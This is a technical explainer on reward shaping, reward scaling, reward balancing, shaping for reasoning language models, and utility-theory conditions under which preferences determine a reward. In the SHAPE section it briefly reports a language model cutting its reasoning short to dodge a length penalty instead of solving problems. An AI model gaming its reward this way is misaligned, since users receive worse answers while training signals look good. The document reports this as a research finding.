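Noise also slows learning. Suppose a learner tries two policies several times each and keeps the one with the higher average return. Laud and DeJong show that the number of trials needed is proportional to the sum of the two variances, divided by the square of the difference in means. In the example with states A and B, taking always returns 1, while waiting and then collecting returns 1.8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. By their formula, about 8 trials of each policy are enough to choose correctly 95% of the time.

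Redistributing reward over successor states can greatly change the number of trials needed. If waiting gives 20 for reaching B and −80 for ending the episode, the average is still 0, but the learner needs about 23,000 trials. If waiting instead gives −0.36 for reaching B and 1.44 for ending the episode, the noise disappears. Waiting and then collecting returns exactly 1.44 every time, so one trial of each policy is enough.

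Potential shaping makes no difference to this learner. It lowers every return from A by the same Φ(A), which changes neither the variances nor the difference in means. Shaping can help only if the agent learns from something shorter than a whole episode.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Q-learning is a method of this kind. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a fraction α of the way towards

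r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it received. The difference between this target and the old estimate is called the error. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping a Q-learner's reward with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to its starting estimates. The proof compares two learners:

1. The shaped learner starts with some table Q and receives the shaping rewards. The unshaped learner receives only the original rewards, but its estimates in each state s start higher by Φ(s).
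2. Suppose both learners make the same transition from s to s′. The shaped learner's error is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).
3. The unshaped learner's error is r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)). Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal.
4. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the tables still differ by Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later step.

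If the learners also choose actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state, they have the same probabilities for their next action. This covers agents that always choose the action with the highest estimate (greedy agents), agents that usually do so but occasionally act at random, and softmax agents. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to the related algorithm Sarsa and to other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates. It also covers versions with eligibility traces, which pass each error back to earlier steps.

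For example, the deliberately bad potential, with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −5, can delay learning. Suppose α is 0.1, the shaped learner's estimates start at 0, and its first action is to wait, which leads to B. Its error is −5.5. An unshaped learner that starts with estimates of 1 in A and −5 in B and also waits has the same error, 0.9 × (−5) − 1 = −5.5. Both lower their estimate for waiting by 0.55. Their estimates for taking are already correct, so in later episodes a greedy agent always takes and never discovers that waiting is better. An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually correct the mistake, but the bad starting estimates delay it.

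In a never-ending process, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged but can still affect learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to lowering all the starting estimates by 10. This makes the agent less inclined to try unfamiliar actions, because any action it has tried is likely to look better than one it hasn't. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when an agent must reach a goal and its starting estimates are too low, finding the goal even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

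The equivalence doesn't hold for agents that use the absolute size of their Q-values, such as one that stops exploring once an estimate passes a threshold. A single table of initial Q-values also can't reproduce a potential that changes during training. With continuous states there is no table to fill in, but Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful there, since any function of the state can serve as a potential even if the agent's representation is limited.

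### Why scaling is not neutral

Multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect on a greedy Q-learner's choices as dividing its starting estimates by 100. If the estimates start at 0, its choices don't change. But if a designer sets them high to encourage exploration, the scaling removes most of that encouragement.

Scaling has a larger effect on policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. The simplest rule changes the policy in proportion to the return and a fixed step size, so multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 100. Suppose an agent in A is equally likely to take or wait, the step size is 1, and the agent chooses to take. Its probability of waiting falls from 50% to about 38%. If the rewards are 100 times larger, it falls almost to zero, and the agent will practically never try waiting again.

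An entropy bonus changes the optimal policy because the agent must balance reward against randomness. With a bonus of weight 1, the best policy in the example waits in A with probability 0.72 but collects in B with probability only 0.49, because returning gives the agent more random choices and therefore more bonuses. If we multiply the rewards by 10 and leave the bonus alone, these probabilities rise to about 0.99 and 0.999. Dividing the weight of the bonus by 10 has the same effect.

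Some training methods cancel the scale of the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), widely used for language models, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling all the rewards then changes nothing, but a small addition to some of them can have a large effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, give incorrect answers a reward of 0 and correct ones between 0.8 and 1, depending on the quality of the reasoning. If every answer in a group is correct, quality alone determines the normalised rewards, however small its weight. Strictly, rewarding quality changes the set of optimal policies, because a policy that always answers correctly but reasons badly is optimal only when quality isn't rewarded.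 Zhang and colleagues state that their reward preserves the set.

### Solving a problem by changing its reward

Equivalent rewards can also be used to find an optimal policy. Most algorithms improve the policy while keeping the reward fixed. Reward balancing, which Mustafin and colleagues introduced in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024), instead adjusts the reward, keeping it equivalent to the original, until always choosing the action with the largest immediate reward is optimal.

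Each adjustment is averaged potential shaping, which adds γE[δ(s′)] − δ(s) to the reward for some potential δ and so leaves all advantages unchanged. The aim is to reach a "normal form" in which the largest reward in every state is 0. An agent that always chooses a zero-reward action then has a return of 0, and no policy can do better because no reward is positive. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) proves that exactly one reward in normal form can be reached from each starting reward. This reward consists of the optimal advantages, so optimal actions have reward 0 and all others have negative rewards.

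Setting δ = V⋆ would reach the normal form in one step, but V⋆ is what the algorithm is trying to find. A simple alternative is to set δ(s) to the largest current reward in each state and repeat. In the example, this takes two rounds:

| Action | Original reward | After δ(A) = 1, δ(B) = 2 | After δ(A) = 0.44, δ(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 0 | −0.44 |
| wait | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| collect | 2 | 0 | 0 |
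| return | 0 | −1.1 | −0.704 |

At first, taking has the larger immediate reward in A. The first round moves the value of reaching B into the reward for waiting, and the second produces the normal form. The adjustments add up to 1.44 in A and 2 in B, which are the optimal values. (This version is value iteration, a standard algorithm, written in terms of rewards.)

Baroncini and colleagues treat the choice of δ as a control problem, with the reward as the system and δ as the input. They allow only adjustments that keep all rewards at or below zero and don't move the optimal values further from zero. They also extend the method to unknown dynamics. An adjustment calculated from an inaccurate model can change the advantages, so they derive probabilistic bounds on how far random sampling can move an update from its average. In their simulations, their method produced better policies than the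 existing balancing method. They say the existing method already needs no more samples than the best results for Q-learning and can be fully parallelized.

### Shaping for models that reason

Language models often learn to solve mathematical problems from a reward for the final answer alone, although the reasoning before it may run to thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time). Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, add a potential to provide feedback along the way. They divide the reasoning into segments at points where the model is uncertain what to write next. At each boundary, they make the model answer immediately several times, and the potential Φ is the fraction of correct answers. The learning signal for a segment is

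outcome + 0.3 × (γₖΦ(after) − Φ(before))

where the outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The discount γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore has a shaping term of only 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, while a very short one has almost 0.1.

Ai and colleagues give up policy invariance so that the model will prefer shorter solutions. They prove a weaker guarantee, that correct solutions always have a higher total reward than incorrect ones if the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. A fixed discount would not restore the 1999 guarantee, because each segment receives only its own shaping term and the terms don't cancel over the rest of the solution. The potential also changes as the model improves. To avoid such changes, *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on predicted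 length, recommends training the potential in advance and then keeping it fixed.

Ai and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of mathematical problems.

| Model | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, SHAPE | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | −31.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | −30.5% |
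| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | −23.3% |

SHAPE also gives more credit to tokens where the model was uncertain, so these gains don't come from shaping alone. Further tests on the first model isolate the effect of the discount. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the model used 13% more tokens than with the full method on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and 22% more on the 2025 edition, though still fewer than with GRPO. Letting the discount fall as low as 0.7 saved about another quarter of the tokens, but accuracy fell sharply. Ai and colleagues conclude that the model was cutting its reasoning short to avoid the penalty instead of solving the problem.

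## How does this compare with the uniqueness of utility functions?

Economists have an older theorem about how far an agent's choices determine the numbers behind them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published its proof in 1947. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has four axioms, listed here as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give them in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*:

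- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: in that case, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

A ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when some function u assigns a number, or utility, to each outcome so that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that another function v represents the same ranking exactly when v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

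One way to construct u is to give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each other outcome is as good as getting the best outcome with some probability p and the worst otherwise, so its utility is p. The only arbitrary choices were the 1 and the 0. Any other utility function for the same preferences must put each outcome the same fraction p of the way from the worst to the best.

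### Lotteries over complete trajectories

In reinforcement learning, we can treat each complete trajectory as an outcome and its return as the utility. From A, taking returns 1. Waiting returns 1.8 if the agent is lucky and then collects, and 0 if it is unlucky. The return from taking is therefore 5/9 of the way from the unlucky return to the lucky one, so an agent that ranks lotteries by expected return is indifferent between taking and a lottery with a 5/9 chance of the lucky trajectory and a 4/9 chance of the unlucky one.

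By the uniqueness clause, two rewards produce the same preferences over these lotteries exactly when their returns satisfy

G₂(ξ) = a × G₁(ξ) + b

for every trajectory ξ from an initial state, with a positive. Multiplying the rewards by a accounts for the first term, and only potential shaping can account for b. Shaping lowers each return by Φ(s₀), so the change is the same for all trajectories only if all initial states have the same potential. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories determine the reward up to positive scaling and shaping with equal potential at all initial states. (Rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach are also free.)

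The potentials must be equal because a lottery can include trajectories with different starting states. If an episode could start in A or B, raising only Φ(B) would lower the return of every trajectory from B relative to those from A. Skalse and Abate's criterion for agreement in every environment compares only trajectories that start in the same state, so it allows any potential.

Redistribution over successor states is not on the list, because it changes the returns of individual trajectories.

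### Why optimal policies reveal less

In a given environment, each policy produces one lottery over trajectories, and an optimal policy shows only which of the available lotteries is best. In the example, waiting and collecting gives an 80% chance of the lucky trajectory and a 20% chance of the unlucky one. An observer who already knows that the lucky trajectory is better, and sees the agent wait, learns that the utility of taking is less than 0.8 of the way from the unlucky trajectory's utility to the lucky one's. The agent's full preferences would determine that fraction exactly, as 5/9. Without knowing already which outcome of waiting is better, the observer can't tell from the agent's choice, because redistribution can reverse their order.

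Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction needs a lottery for every probability, and this environment offers only one lottery for waiting. If the observer could vary the chance of reaching B, the agent would switch from taking to waiting when that chance reached 5/9. A ranking of all policies contains many more comparisons than the optimal policies do, but only between lotteries that this environment can produce.

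### When can a utility be written as a sum of rewards?

The four axioms give each trajectory a utility, but they don't guarantee that it is a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that we could always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it causes. However, this reward may depend on everything that happened before, so the agent would need to remember its whole history to calculate it. For the reward to depend only on the current transition, the preferences must satisfy a further condition.

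In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) considers preferences over "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy. The paper adds three axioms to the original four. The agent must be indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state. Its preferences over infinite plans must be the limit of its preferences over long finite ones. Finally, it must be dynamically consistent, meaning that it ranks plans for the future the same way just before taking an action as just after, while the next state is still unknown.

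Dynamic consistency produces the reward. For a fixed state s and action a, the agent ranks the plans Π before acting by U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π. After acting, it ranks them by the expected value of U(s′, Π). These two rankings are the same, and both use expected utility, so by the uniqueness clause one must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

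The added constant is the reward and the multiplier is the discount factor. But the axioms allow the discount factor to differ between states and actions, and even to exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

Pitis gives an example that no single discount factor fits. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. Four other plans involve jumping:

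| Start | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Jump down at once | 80 |
| Middle | Walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| High | Jump down twice at once | 70 |
| High | Walk one step, then jump twice | 60 |

If γ is 0.9, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and a step along the high path must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −20 and staying on the high path forever is worth −30, which reverses the original preference. This reversal happens at every fixed γ below 1. The utilities fit if a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875.

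A fixed discount factor can still represent the optimal policy. Pitis proves that for any γ, exactly one reward R(s, a) gives all the correct optimal values and Q-values. This reward comes from the same construction that compensates for a new discount factor, and it can likewise rank suboptimal policies incorrectly.

Since prospects can start in different states, U is unique up to a scale and one constant for all states. With a single discount factor, adding b to U adds (1 − γ)b to every reward. If b could differ between states, averaged potential shaping would be allowed again. Pitis concedes that an agent only chooses between prospects that start in the same state, so comparisons across states are hypothetical. He justifies them by imagining a designer who must choose without knowing which state the agent will be in.

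Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use finite trajectories instead of prospects and need only one extra axiom. They consider three versions, each stronger than the one before:

- Memorylessness: a shared past never changes which of two futures is better. The utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ is then r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where m(t) is a positive multiplier.
- Additivity: replacing the shared past with another one also makes no difference when the futures are only parts of larger lotteries. All the multipliers can then be 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. (To include discounting, we can treat it as a chance that the process ends at each step.)
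- Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility of a trajectory from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s), for some function φ.

In the first two cases, the reward is unique up to positive scaling. In the third, φ is unique up to scaling and an added constant, and the whole reward is a difference of potentials. Such a reward didn't affect the agent's choices in earlier sections, but it does here because finite trajectories can stop in different states.

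### The temporal indifference axiom

Bowling and colleagues combine these ideas to examine the reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising expected reward. They define a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories. A history is a sequence of transitions, and ε is the empty history. For any transition t and lottery A, t·A is the lottery in which t happens first and A follows.

Their new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires the agent to be indifferent between two mixtures, for all lotteries A and B and every transition t:

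- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

Here γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the transition. If γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half. The agent will experience either A or B, each equally likely, and the axiom makes it indifferent to which of them t delays. With γ(t) = 0.9, t comes before A in the first mixture with probability of about 0.526. In terms of utility, the axiom is equivalent to

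u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

So putting t first shrinks every difference in utility by the same factor.

The Markov reward theorem states that a ranking satisfies the original four axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when some reward r and discount function γ give

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, and the agent ranks lotteries by expected u. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, and γ is the function in the axiom.

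The proof starts with the utility function u given by the original four axioms, with its additive constant chosen so that u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that contains only t. Setting A = h and B = ε in the equation above gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which rearranges to the formula in the theorem. Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, so it has the same value for any two histories h₁ and h₂. Rearranging that equality gives the axiom.

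Bowling and colleagues apply this to policies by counting one policy as at least as good as another if its n-step histories are at least as good as the other's for all large enough n. This definition covers tasks that end, discounted tasks and tasks judged by average reward. They specify what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis.

### Why only the scale remains free

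Potential shaping is missing from this uniqueness result because the agent compares histories of different lengths. With a fixed discount factor, shaping changes the utility of an n-step history by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where and when the history stops. In the example, let Φ(A) = 1.44 and Φ(B) = 2:

| History from A | Original utility | Utility after shaping |
|---|---|---|
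| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| Take | 1 | −0.44 |
| Wait and reach B | 0 | 0.36 |

Taking was the best of the three and is now the worst. Neither version is wrong for an agent that continues from B, but they assign different values to stopping there.

The empty history also rules out adding a constant. If we add b to every utility, ε gets a utility of b, and a history's utility is no longer just the discounted sum of its rewards. If we add the constant to the rewards instead, longer histories gain more than shorter ones, and ε gains nothing. Zero reward is therefore meaningful for an agent with these preferences, since a transition has a positive reward exactly when the agent prefers it to nothing happening.

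Comparisons with the empty history can even determine the scale if they come from Skalse and colleagues' noisy expert, whose choice probabilities are proportional to exp(β × return). If p is the probability of choosing a single transition over the empty trajectory, the reward for that transition is

(1/β) × log(p/(1 − p))

With β = 1, an expert who prefers taking to nothing about 73% of the time must assign it a reward of 1.

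An expert who makes no mistakes and ranks only individual trajectories may reveal much less. If the first step has a positive reward and every later step has a reward of 0, any other positive reward for the first step gives the same ranking. In another of Skalse and colleagues' environments, one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 1 + γ. Taking the second action once ties with taking the first one twice, and this tie determines the ratio of the rewards.

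### The discount factor as part of the preference

The shaping theorems take the discount factor as given. In the Markov reward theorem, it comes from the agent's preferences. If the agent isn't indifferent between A and B, then

γ(t) = (u(t·A) − u(t·B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

and changing the scale or constant of u leaves this ratio the same. Two agents with identical rewards and different discount factors therefore have different preferences.

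The axiom also allows different discount factors for different transitions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts it to the more common case of a single discount factor and calls the result "Fixed Discount Indifference".

### Policy preferences that no reward expresses

If a goal is a single deterministic policy, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh express it with a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* allows a goal to be a set of acceptable policies. These must all have the same return from the start, and every other deterministic policy must have a lower one. The paper gives two examples, each with two states and two actions, that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current transition) can express.

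In the first example, the only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. The agent starts on the left and the second action keeps it there, so changing the policy's action on the right never affects its return. An unacceptable policy therefore ties with the acceptable one. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so nobody who cares only about what happens can prefer one to the other. The example also depends on judging policies by their return from the starting state. Under the stricter definition of optimality used in earlier sections, the reward of 1 and −1 makes the acceptable policy the only optimal one.

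In the second example, the two acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. A reward that makes both of them optimal also makes every state-by-state mix of them optimal, including the two policies that take the same action in both states. Choosing another transition function or discount factor doesn't change this.

Bowling and colleagues reply that this goal violates temporal γ-indifference, which implies that earlier events can weaken or remove a preference between two futures but never reverse it. Here the designer prefers the second action on the right if the agent took the first action on the left, and prefers the first if it took the second. They note that if the state on the right also recorded which action the agent took on the left, an ordinary reward could favour the other one.

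This reply explains why the reward fails, but the goal may still be reasonable. Someone might well want an agent to alternate, or to keep to whichever side of the road it first chose. Whether a reward can express such a goal depends on what the state includes, which the designer may not control.

Goals like this are not rare. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed with any reward, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. A reward can express more goals, though still not the alternating one, if acceptable policies only have to beat all the others and can have different returns. For example, it can then rule out just one of four policies, which it can't do if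 the other three must tie.

### Changing the axioms

Some goals violate the original four axioms instead. Bowling and colleagues show that a hard constraint can break independence. In the running example, suppose the designer wants the highest return subject to at most a 10% chance of the unlucky outcome. Waiting and collecting has a 20% chance, so the designer prefers taking. Independence requires this preference to stay the same when each option is mixed half and half with taking. Mixing waiting with taking lowers the chance of the unlucky outcome to exactly 10% and gives an expected return of 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.22. Mixing taking with itself is still taking, which returns 1. The designer now prefers the mixture that includes waiting, which violates independence.

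An entropy bonus conflicts with independence too. Independence implies that a coin flip between two equally good actions is as good as either one, but an agent with the bonus prefers the coin flip. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to randomness from the environment. The bonus then follows from the axioms.

Other work replaces the single Markov reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic objectives, in which a second reward matters only when options tie on the first. Such preferences violate continuity because no gain in the second reward can make up for a loss in the first. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including the alternating ones. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in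 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the past but keeps a form of dynamic consistency, which requires that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, it is also at least as good now.

These alternatives have drawbacks. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy orderings that each can express. Many can express orderings that others can't, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimise in general.

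### How far each kind of information determines the reward

The table compares these results with those from earlier sections. It ignores rewards for transitions that never happen. The last column gives the number of degrees of freedom left in the example's five rewards when every episode starts in A. The discount factor is also determined only in the row on lotteries over finite trajectories; the other rows assume it is known.

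| Information about the reward | Changes to the reward that it can't detect | Free numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices between finite trajectories, with β known | None | 0 |
| Preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories of every length | Positive scaling | 1 |
| Returns of complete trajectories from the initial states | Shaping with potential 0 at the initial states | 1 |
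| All Q-values of a known policy | Redistribution | 1 |
| Noisy choices between complete trajectories, with β known | Shaping with equal potential at the initial states | 2 |
| Preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at the initial states, and positive scaling | 3 |
| A softmax agent's policy, with β known | Shaping and redistribution | 3 |
| The ranking of all policies | Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling | 4 |
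| The set of optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation | 5, within limits |
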